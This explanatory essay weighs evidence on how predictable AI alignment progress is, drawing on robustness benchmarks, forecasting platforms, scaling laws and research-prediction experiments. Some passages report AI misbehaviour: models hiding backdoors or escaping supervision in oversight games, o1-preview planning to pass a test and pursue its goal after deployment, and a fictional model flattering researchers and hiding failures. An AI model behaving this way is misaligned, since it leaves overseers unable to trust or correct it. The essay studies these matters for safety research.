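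A good forecast in 2021 needed to anticipate progress in image generation and how much computing power researchers would devote to small photographs. Even on a fixed test, the record did not change for more than a year and then rose by four points. Researchers use scaling laws for robustness, which relate accuracy to data and computing power, to try to make such gains more predictable.

### What a test on small photographs can show

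This benchmark is good evidence on the narrow question of whether people can forecast a safety property that the field has agreed how to measure. In this test, an attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, or about 3% of the range. A classifier that improves on the test has become harder to fool with such changes.

Even within image classification, that is a limited achievement. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models against several types of alteration and counted the worst result, which opened a gap of about 23.5 points. Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures, which the headline number doesn't measure. MeanSparse classifies 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. A forecaster could therefore predict robust accuracy correctly without knowing whether anyone would want to use the model.

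The test is even less informative about chatbots. An attacker writing a jailbreak can use any words, with no equivalent of the 3% limit, and succeeds by getting a forbidden answer rather than a wrong label. A score on photographs also doesn't measure whether a language model is honest or whether people can supervise its work. The contest contains only one scored forecast about an alignment sub-problem, and it covers the form of that problem that is easiest to measure. One such forecast is too little evidence to establish that alignment progress is generally slower than forecasters expect.

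### Questions about solving the whole problem

A much broader Metaculus question about alignment, *Will the control problem be solved*, asks whether this will happen before "weak" artificial general intelligence (AGI) is created, roughly a single AI system that passes a fixed set of varied tests. The control problem includes alignment and other ways of keeping an AI system safe, such as restricting what it can do. In November 2025, the median forecast from 212 forecasters was 1.0%. The mean was 4.5%, so a minority must have given much higher probabilities.

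The Metaculus question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* is about aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and has a deadline of 30 June 2027. Its wording follows the goal OpenAI set its Superalignment team in 2023. In June 2026, the forecast was 1%, with 218 forecasters. The forecast is about an announcement, which OpenAI could make whether or not its solution works.

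A 1% forecast for the whole problem is compatible with very different views of its parts. Suppose a solution requires progress on five sub-problems. Someone who gives each an independent 40% chance will put the whole at 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Someone who thinks four of them are 95% likely and the fifth only 1.2% likely will also arrive at about 1%. A funder would want to treat these cases very differently, because every sub-problem needs work in the first, while success in the second depends almost entirely on the fifth.

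The forecast for the control problem also depends on both progress on safety and the speed of progress on capabilities. Metaculus's *AI safety and timelines*, an essay from April 2022, reported that the question then stood at 10%. The forecast could have fallen a long way towards its later 1% even if forecasters' view of safety research had stayed the same, because an earlier AGI would leave researchers less time. If researchers have a 1% chance of finding a solution each year, they have a 14% chance of finding one in fifteen years but only a 3% chance in three. Metaculus's median date for the first AGI moved from 2043 to 2037 while the essay was being written.

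Scoring forecasts on these questions won't reveal much either, because someone who is far too pessimistic about alignment will score almost the same as someone who is right. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% earns a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 10% earns 0.01 (lower is better). That difference is about a twentieth of the difference between the scores for forecasts of 40% and 60% on a question that resolves no.

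A consensus near 1% on such a question is a reason to doubt any plan that relies on a complete solution arriving before weak AGI, but it doesn't help in choosing between interpretability and scalable oversight.

### Few questions about the parts

The 2022 essay noted that Metaculus had few questions about what safety research would achieve. Most of those it found were about the number of papers or grants. It warned against using these counts to measure progress, partly because some organisations don't publish their safety research and partly because the keywords that identify a safety paper may change over ten years.

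Forecasts of paper counts have a poor record. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from a set commissioned by Open Philanthropy. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the number of papers. Prieto suggested that over six months or so, the number of new papers may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

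Overall, about 70% of the forecasts did better than spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. This result may be better than it sounds, because, as one reader of the analysis pointed out, even a perfect forecast can lose this comparison. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice will beat an even spread only two times in three, because the less likely totals come up the rest of the time.

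Metaculus lists several safety questions besides the one about OpenAI, but many are about institutions. In June 2026, forecasters gave a 49% chance that a new AI safety organisation with at least three G7 countries would form before 2029, and a 10% chance that the head of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet would pledge limits on AI autonomy before 2027. The question closest to a research result is whether alignment experts will consider alignment techniques sufficient, but it covers all techniques together. Its value was 19.8%, which Metaculus labels an "estimate" and not a "chance", so it is probably the share of experts that forecasters expect to agree.

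Manifold has a few markets on interpretability, but they resolve based on either a count of activity or one person's opinion. Resolved and scored public questions on scalable oversight and the detection of deception are hard to find. The 2023 list commissioned by Open Philanthropy contains suitable draft questions, but they won't provide a track record until people forecast on them and someone resolves them.

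The forecaster Nuño Sempere explains part of this shortage in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. Platforms prefer questions with precise answers, but such questions often have little to do with anyone's decisions. He suggests asking whether particular safety research agendas will succeed, or how Open Philanthropy will later judge its own safety grants. He admits that these might be worse forecasting questions; a funder, for example, has reasons to judge its own grants favorably.

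One remedy Sempere discusses is to write several overlapping questions about an imprecise concept and combine the answers into an index. For deception detection, the index might include a method's hit rate on planted lies, its false alarm rate on honest answers, and its performance on a kind of lie its developers had never seen. This would take more work than a single question, and Sempere warns that near-duplicate questions are dull to forecast. Platforms rarely pay well, so their forecasters are mostly hobbyists who spend little time on each question. A little time may be enough for a familiar benchmark, but judging a new oversight method can require reading the research closely.

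### Forecasts of AI capabilities for 2025

Forecasting data is more plentiful for AI capabilities than for alignment. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI.

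The table gives the median forecast for each benchmark and the share of the predicted gain that occurred. A share of 100% means the forecast was exactly right. Starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, where available.

| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Share of predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
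| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

By this measure, the robustness forecast for June 2022 scored roughly zero, well below any of these. This may be partly because each new general-purpose model can raise the scores on all five of these benchmarks, while robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 improves only when somebody trains a classifier specially for it. In a year without such a project, the record stays the same, however fast the rest of AI advances. Many alignment measures probably behave more like robustness in this respect, although a failure such as sycophancy can be tested on every new model.

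The survey's safety questions measured how dangerous models were becoming, rather than progress on alignment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, rated its models in four areas, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise during 2025. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question. Three related questions are too few to be strong evidence of poor forecasting.

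The fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025. The same could happen to any alignment question that depends on a company's own definitions.

The survey had no questions about whether models would become more honest, whether interpretability tools would catch more planted flaws, or whether people would get better at supervising AI work. The omission is striking because three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

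### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed story about how AI might progress from 2025 to the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project's own review, compares the first part of the story with actual events. It calculates how fast each measurable quantity moved relative to the scenario and concludes that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

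That figure is an average of category averages, a method chosen because seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The predictions cover topics such as benchmark scores, revenue, company valuations and computing power, and none is about progress on alignment.

Alignment appears only in the story. A fictional company trains its model to be honest but cannot tell whether the model is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things people can check. Finding out would require reading the model's internal activity, and in the story's late 2025, interpretability is "not yet advanced enough" for that. Researchers also find that the model flatters them and, in a few staged demonstrations, hides its failures to get better ratings.

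The authors gave none of these claims a numerical grade. They assessed only one safety claim in that passage, that 2025 would bring no unprompted incident as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or abused users. They named a possible counterexample, the "MechaHitler" episode, in which xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts, but they weren't sure it counted because users had prompted some of the behaviour.

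The interpretability claim was probably right, but predicting that a young field won't solve its hardest problem within eight months requires no view about how fast the field is moving. A forecast that interpretability tools would find, say, six out of ten planted flaws by December 2025 could have proved too high or too low, and the result could have been used to estimate the pace of safety progress, as was done for capabilities.

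## Trend lines, scaling laws and base rates

To estimate the pace of progress on a safety property, a forecaster needs a series of past scores. She plots them against time, computing power or general capability, fits a curve, and extends it to predict later scores. The prediction can depend almost entirely on which curve she picks.

### One series and three curves

RobustBench's test on small photographs provides one of the longest series of scores for any safety property. A strong model from 2019 scored 59.53% under attack. Leading models scored 65.87% in 2020, 66.56% in 2021, 70.69% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024.

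A straight line through these five points rises by 2.5 points a year. But accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a forecaster might prefer a curve whose distance from 100% shrinks by the same proportion every year. Or she might set the ceiling at 90%, where Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues expect progress to stop (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). The curves, fitted by least squares, give these forecasts.

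| Curve | 2026 | 2030 | Reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 78.8% | 88.8% | about 2032 |
| Levels off at 100% | 77.3% | 83.3% | about 2046 |
| Levels off at 90% | 76.7% | 81.5% | never |

All the curves fit the past scores to within 2.1 points, so the data aren't enough to tell which is right. Depending on the curve, the answer to the 2023 list's question about when robustness will reach 95% is 2032, 2046 or never. The forecaster needs some other reason to choose a curve, such as a theory of why progress should slow down.

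So far all three forecasts look too optimistic. RobustBench still ranks the 2024 model first with 73.71%, which is 3 to 5 points below the forecasts for 2026. Bunzel gives a higher figure of 75.28% for MeanSparse, but that is its score against the standard attacks. A stronger attack reduces it to 73.10%, and the leaderboard now ranks MeanSparse second, so 73.71% is the better record figure.

### Robustness against computing power

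Time is a crude horizontal axis, because a record can stand for a year just because nobody trained a bigger model. Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, used computing power instead. They trained classifiers of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted formulas such as

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*.

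Here *L* is the model's loss, a measure of its error on both altered and unaltered pictures. *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the results. A larger model and training set shrink the first two terms but do not reduce *E*. The researchers also let *B* and *E* vary with the quality of the synthetic pictures.

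The method worked well for short extrapolations. The formula accurately predicted losses on two sets of pictures that the researchers had left out of the fit. Using their scaling laws and roughly as much computing power as the 2023 model in the series above, they trained a model less than a third as large, which scored 71.59% compared with the 2023 model's 70.69%. A bigger run then produced the 73.71% record.

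In the paper's best-known estimate, Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Their best model took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends the curve to about a billion times the computation of any run it is based on.

They fitted three formulas, and the results show how uncertain this is. For one source of pictures, the simplest formula, which has no floor, predicted a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations. The two with a floor predicted 0.61 and 0.63, and put the floor at 0.56 and 0.55. The simplest formula's prediction is therefore below the lowest loss possible under the other two at any budget. The three agree much more closely on how to divide a budget between model size and training data, which is the more practical question.

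The researchers also looked for independent evidence of the ceiling. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best model. Assuming people would get all the other pictures right, average human accuracy on the whole test is 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit. People seem to fall short because the attack sometimes changes a picture so much that it no longer shows the labelled object. With help from GPT-4's answers, the team judged 727 pictures invalid. Excluding them raises the model's score to 79.49%, so part of its apparent shortfall came from faults in the test. Three team members are a small sample, though, and their agreement with the predicted limit doesn't confirm the 10³⁰ figure.

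A later study, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), compares image models of many sizes and finds a different trend, with no plateau. It fits the attackers' success rate, in percent, as 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀(*x*), where *x* is the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase in size lowers the rate by about 13 points. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it implies a success rate of zero at about 35 billion parameters and a negative one beyond that. The attacks were also different. They included random noise, masks and collections of corrupted pictures, mostly not tailored to the model under test. Resistance to those may keep improving with size even if resistance to a determined attacker stalls.

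### Safety scores against general capability

If a safety score rises as models become more capable, anyone who can forecast capabilities can forecast that score too. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of twelve capability benchmarks on which a few dozen language models differed most. They used this combination, which captured about 70% of the variation among chat models, as a capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the more capable model is always safer on the test, and −1 means it is always less safe.

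| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −0.88 |

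For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675. By that standard, about half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. The title refers to the risk that developers will present ordinary capability gains as safety research.

These correlations are useful to a forecaster whether they are positive or negative. She can expect TruthfulQA scores to rise without targeted effort, and hazardous knowledge to increase unless developers remove it or block access to it. Jailbreak resistance is harder to predict because the next model's capability gives her little information about it. A rank correlation also gives only the order of the models, not how much their scores differ. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that measures power-seeking and harm, more capable models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.50, but the scores barely differed.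 The correlations also describe models trained with the methods of the time, so a developer who trains specifically against sycophancy could break its link with capability.

Ren and colleagues also claim that it is hard to tell by argument which benchmarks will track capability. Robustness is their best example. One could argue that smarter models won't fall for simple tricks, or that attackers will improve as fast as defenders, and each argument fits some of the data. Scores on ANLI, a fixed collection of tricky questions about text, had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, while resistance to three kinds of jailbreak had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. However, Ren and colleagues didn't collect forecasts beforehand, so they couldn't measure how badly people would have guessed. Hendrycks, a co-author, had done reasonably well in 2022, when he expected capability to help with moral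 decision-making and to make power-seeking worse.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with more models. It ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more closely related to capability than to other tests with the same label. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main findings held for models released before and after October 2024, which suggests that Ren and colleagues' basic result was not limited to one generation of models.

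The newer study gives less reason to expect a trend on one test to hold on another. Two benchmarks meant to measure refusal of harmful requests often rank models quite differently. Desai and colleagues estimated the effects of scoring format and concept together, and found that sharing a format raised the correlation between two benchmarks by about twice as much as sharing a concept. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A rising refusal score might therefore mean that models have become better at recognising danger or only more cautious, so a forecaster should ask for scores on both harmful and harmless requests.

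Small samples can create trends that aren't there. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared tests of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents tended to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks themselves, with a correlation of −0.64. With eighteen models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the eighteen at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Many alignment measures have fewer than seven comparable data points, so an apparent trend in them could easily be due to chance.

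It is unclear whether agents are becoming more or less safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that on several independently developed benchmarks, more capable agents were either easier to attack or more prone to misbehave unprompted. The paper does not verify those results, and the benchmarks differ widely in method. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that agents will get safer by default.

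### Oversight when the overseer is weaker

Scalable oversight has no long record of scores, so Engels, Baek and colleagues made their own by having language models play four games (*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, 2025). In each game, a "Houdini" tries to escape supervision and a "Guard" tries to stop it. In Mafia, five villagers look for a hidden killer. In Debate, the Guard is the judge and the debaters are Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides malicious behaviour in a program and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to break out of a fictional company.

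Every model received one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. As in chess, the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equally rated players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. The researchers plotted these ratings against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected a flat stretch for models too weak to play, then a straight rise, then another flat stretch once models play perfectly. A simple counting game showed all three stages. For the oversight games, they relied mostly on the straight part.

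The slopes differed from game to game. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis, which is favorable for oversight. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more from capability than Guards did. The better Houdinis were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they didn't hide them more cleverly.

The main forecast concerns a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Whether adding steps helps depends on how far the game favours the overseer. Suppose that both sides' ratings rise point for point with general capability and that the game favours neither side. A single Guard 400 points behind its opponent in general capability succeeds 9% of the time. Adding a model halfway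 between them lowers this to 6%, because the chain then needs two successes at 24% each. If the game gives Guards a 400-point advantage, however, the single Guard succeeds 50% of the time and the two-step chain 58%.

Engels and colleagues estimated success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames when the final system is 400 general points above the first overseer and each game uses its best number of steps. The rates generally fall as the gap widens. Debate's much higher rate is still hardly better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time.

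These figures are useful for comparing games but are a weak basis for predicting whether people will keep control of real systems. The researchers told the models to misbehave, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. Their extrapolation assumes that the lines stay straight, although in their own theory performance eventually levels off. The horizontal axis is also questionable, since Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.62 between Chatbot Arena ratings and general capability. Playing the same games with newer models would be a straightforward test. If the fitted lines predict those models' win rates, the method deserves more trust at larger gaps.

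### Why trends break

A fixed set of trick questions gets easier as models improve, but a person writing jailbreaks can study each new defence and look for its weakness. Even on RobustBench, a better attack lowered MeanSparse's score by more than two points without any change to the model. The UK AI Security Institute found that experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one chatbot's safeguards against biological misuse, and over seven hours for a model released six months later. A forecaster who extrapolates from this improvement has to assume that nobody will discover and share a much faster method.

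Benchmarks also saturate. Desai and colleagues discarded four because the best models scored barely higher than the median model. Scores on a saturated benchmark level off even if models are still getting safer, so a forecaster may mistake the limit of the test for a limit on progress.

Some benchmark scores reward unwanted behaviour. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of agents' actions are unsafe, and about 53% of the records are. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 53% of the time, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models they scored. A developer could therefore produce an upward trend by making a model label more records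 unsafe, without making it better at telling safe records from unsafe ones. Reporting accuracy separately for safe and unsafe records would reveal this.

Models that recognise tests are a harder problem for trend lines. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes an experiment in which Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, told OpenAI's o1-preview to pursue a goal above everything else. In one scenario the model reasoned that it had to be deployed to achieve its long-term goal, so it chose the option that would pass the test and planned to pursue the goal afterwards. The instructions encouraged this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. But if later models recognise tests more often, measured misbehaviour could fall steadily and look like progress while their behaviour outside tests stays the same or gets worse.

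### How long hard problems stay open

For many alignment problems there is no trend line to extend, so a forecaster has to start from a base rate, such as how quickly mathematical conjectures are resolved. Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected notable conjectures and recorded how long they had stayed open. The times roughly fitted a constant chance of resolution each year, with a half-life of about 117 years. That is a chance of about 0.6% a year, or 3% over five years. At a constant rate, a conjecture that has been open for fifty years is no more likely to be resolved in the next year than a new one.

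The rate probably understates how quickly mathematicians answer questions in general, because a conjecture that someone proves within a month rarely becomes famous. The same bias affects lists of open problems in alignment. A bigger problem with the comparison is that a conjecture has a precise statement and a proof settles it, whereas researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a solution to the general problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

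AI systems produced proofs of open problems in 2026, so the historical rate is no longer a reliable guide even in mathematics. That rate depended on how many able mathematicians had time for each problem, and AI can add a great deal of labour. If this raised the yearly chance tenfold, the half-life would fall to about 12 years and the chance of a resolution within five years would rise from 3% to 26%. But a count of new proofs can't establish the new rate. AI systems may be solving problems that were open mainly because few people had tried them, while the famous ones remain as hard as before. To measure the rate, someone would have to choose a list of conjectures in advance and record how many are resolved each year and which ones AI systems fail to solve.

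The old base rate is therefore out of date for problems that AI systems can work on and whose solutions people can check. This is less clear for alignment. A computer can verify a formal proof, so researchers can generate thousands of attempts and keep the ones that work. That approach may speed up the parts of alignment with a clear test of success, but it helps much less where, as Carlsmith argues, people can only judge an idea by thinking about it.

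### Steam engines, Moon landings and P versus NP

Another way to find a base rate is to compare alignment with whole fields of engineering or science. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, which runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. P versus NP is the open question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

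In 2026 Roger Dearnaley tried to place alignment on this scale by asking AI models to estimate how many person-years each project had taken. For steam engines he counted only safety work, such as boiler inspection and the development of thermodynamics, and got 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. The estimate for rocketry up to the end of Apollo was about 3.5 million. For alignment and AI safety so far, the estimates ranged from 3,600 to 27,000, with a middle estimate of about 10,000.

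Dearnaley then asked how far the older projects had got after the same amount of work. Steam safety reached that range between about 1870 and 1900, when engineers had more or less solved the problem or were well on the way to solving it. Rocketry reached it between 1945 and 1954, years before anyone seriously planned a Moon landing. He thinks alignment today looks less finished than steam safety was at that stage but more advanced than rocketry was, and he guesses that the work is 10 to 20% done.

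The 10 to 20% figure rests on his judgement of where alignment falls between steam safety and Apollo, supported by his own survey of recent progress. The person-year counts don't determine it. They imply that alignment is between 12% done and already finished if it needs as much work as steam safety, and between 0.1% and 0.8% done if it needs as much as Apollo. The 10 to 20% figure implies that alignment needs 18,000 to 270,000 person-years in total, a fifteenfold range.

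The inputs are also unreliable. ChatGPT's estimates of the alignment work done so far were consistently higher than Claude's, and Dearnaley couldn't find a clear reason. One of his arguments against the Apollo comparison is that investors are already betting that companies can build and control human-level AI, whereas nobody was making a comparable bet on rockets in 1954. But investors may be betting mainly that companies can build it, so high share prices are weak evidence that anyone knows how to control it.

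These errors have less effect on the completion date that Dearnaley's estimate implies, because the field is growing. Suppose the total work ever done on alignment doubles every three years. A field that is 20% finished would then need about seven more years, and one that is 10% finished would need ten. He concludes that alignment probably won't be ready before superintelligence and wants the field to grow more than twice as fast. This reasoning assumes that adding people would speed up the remaining work.

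People who favour the comparison with P versus NP reject that assumption. They think the solution depends on an idea that few researchers are looking for, and that most existing work won't contribute to it. Dearnaley finds this somewhat implausible because safety in other fields usually comes from many layers of precaution and from fixing failures one by one. That is a reasonable starting point, but engineers in those fields could usually learn from accidents, which may not be possible with a system that can resist correction.

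*How difficult is AI Alignment?* makes the disagreement more specific with a ten-level scale of difficulty, based on which technique would be enough. At levels 1 to 3, careful training on human or AI feedback works, and developers can patch mistakes as they appear. Levels 4 to 7 require scalable oversight, then interpretability, and finally dangerous experiments on systems that hide their aims. From level 8, methods that work on weaker systems fail on stronger ones, so the article calls success on today's models "illusory progress". At level 10, alignment is impossible. The same papers, test scores and person-years could therefore represent most of the work needed if alignment is at level 3, or barely a start if it is at level 9.

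## Experiments on predicting research results

However difficult alignment turns out to be, researchers have to decide which experiment to run next. In 2025 and 2026, several teams measured how well people and AI models can predict the results of experiments.

### Picking the better of two methods

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked forecasters to compare two methods, such as two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot. The forecasters read a description of each method, with all results removed, and a list of the benchmarks that researchers had used to compare them. They then predicted which method won on more of those benchmarks.

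The pairs of methods came from papers at AI conferences. Both methods in a pair had to appear in the same paper's results, so that differences in set-up between papers would not determine which did better. Students checked the 1,585 test pairs against the original papers. At least one method in each pair was published after the AI models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned the result from that data.

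For the human comparison, Wen and colleagues chose 45 pairs about language models and recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics. About two-thirds had published on their topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. Each group's majority view was counted, and it was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. An AI system the team had trained for the task was right on 29 (64.4%).

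With only 45 pairs, both figures are very uncertain. The 95% range is about 35% to 63% for the experts and 50% to 77% for the system. If their errors were independent, the 95% range for the difference would run from a 5-point lead for the experts to a 36-point lead for the system. So the experiment is decent evidence that experts are not very good at this task, but weak evidence that the system is better.

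Wen and colleagues also found that the best experts on each topic, taken as a group, scored 60%, which they call a ceiling on human performance. But choosing the best forecasters after seeing the answers inflates their score. If five people tossed coins to judge nine pairs, the best of them would score 69% on average. Individual experts' votes matched the majority 75% of the time, but five coin-tossers would match theirs 69% of the time, because each vote counts towards the majority it is compared with.

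Very little of this concerned alignment. Alignment was one of the five topics, with between 6 and 12 pairs, and in this literature the word often covers any training on human preferences. Random guessing on nine pairs could easily score anywhere from 22% to 78%, so there are too few pairs to tell whether alignment researchers are better or worse than their colleagues at predicting results.

The result still counts against the expectation that people who know a field will beat chance at predicting which method wins a specified experiment. One reason may be that the choices were hard, since conference papers mostly compare methods that somebody thought good enough to publish. Mathematical complexity also often misled the experts, who favoured the more elaborate method in cases where it lost.

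### What training adds

On all 1,585 pairs, which also covered computer vision, robotics and general machine learning, the trained system was right 77% of the time, plus or minus two points. It combines OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which the team trained on 6,000 older pairs, with a search tool that summarises earlier papers. Before that training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% even with the search tool. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the training examples alone were not enough to produce high accuracy.

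The scoring was stricter for AI models than for the experts, who answered only once. Wen and colleagues asked each model about every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. On average, a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that chose arbitrarily but consistently would score 50%.

A model could reach 77% accuracy by exploiting a superficial clue, such as a tendency for newer or longer ideas to win. Wen and colleagues looked for this by checking pairs in which the clue favoured the losing idea. Accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, and adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea didn't lead the system to choose it. An AI model then suggested hundreds of other possible clues. Of the 289 that the team could test, 255 made little difference, though the system did somewhat favour complex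 and specialised methods. The team accepts that the system may rely on clues they didn't think of.

They also tested the system on 33 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, each paired with an existing method. Using unpublished ideas avoids the bias from journals and conferences preferring successes. Researchers had already tested these ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system was right on 21 of the 33, or 63.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 78%. This is encouraging, but the interval includes the 50% expected from guessing.

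A larger follow-up gives a better idea of how far such skill transfers. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks and kept 869 of them for testing. A small model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the rest, was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no special training for the task. Both models had to give the same answer regardless of which idea came first.

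The small model was right on 71% of pairs whose scores were about one standard deviation apart, and on about 85% of those with wider gaps. The close cases are probably more like the choices researchers find hard. The test ideas also came from the same years as the training ideas, which makes the task easier than predicting future results.

When Mule and colleagues tested models on newer results in other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, their best model scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. On Wen and colleagues' test set, the Mule team's best model scored 67.5%, about ten points below the system that Wen's team had trained. Some of what these models learn is therefore useful elsewhere, but much of it is specific to a field and period. A forecaster trained on language leaderboards may not work for interpretability, which has far fewer past results to train on.

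People have done better at a related task in psychology and economics. Researchers there have traded in markets on whether published experiments would replicate, meaning that a new team repeating the experiment would find the same effect. Roughly half of the findings in the large projects replicated, and market prices predicted the outcome correctly about seven times in ten. But the traders could check the original study for warning signs, such as a surprising claim based on a small sample and weak statistics. Someone judging an untested alignment method has no earlier result to inspect. The closest equivalent in alignment would be a market on whether a published finding holds for the next generation of models.

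### Agreement among safety researchers

Most choices in alignment have no benchmark to show which option is best, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could match the judgement of safety researchers. It aimed to measure research taste, the skill of judging in advance which research is worth doing. The project came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The two pairs never talked to each other, so one pair's scores could be used to check the other's.

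The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that agreement improved from 53% to 68%, but the first figure covers all researchers before discussion and the second covers only the confident ones afterwards. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped researchers recognise which of their judgements others would share, although the 68% comes from 65 of the 353 comparisons. On the remaining four-fifths, one researcher's preference did not help predict another's.

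The final benchmark contains 92 pairs, covering 50 of the proposals. For every pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Many pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no single researcher outside the discussion had read both. To estimate human performance, the team therefore randomly picked one outside researcher's score for each proposal and checked whether the preferred proposal had the higher score. It did 77% of the time, or 83% when counting only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

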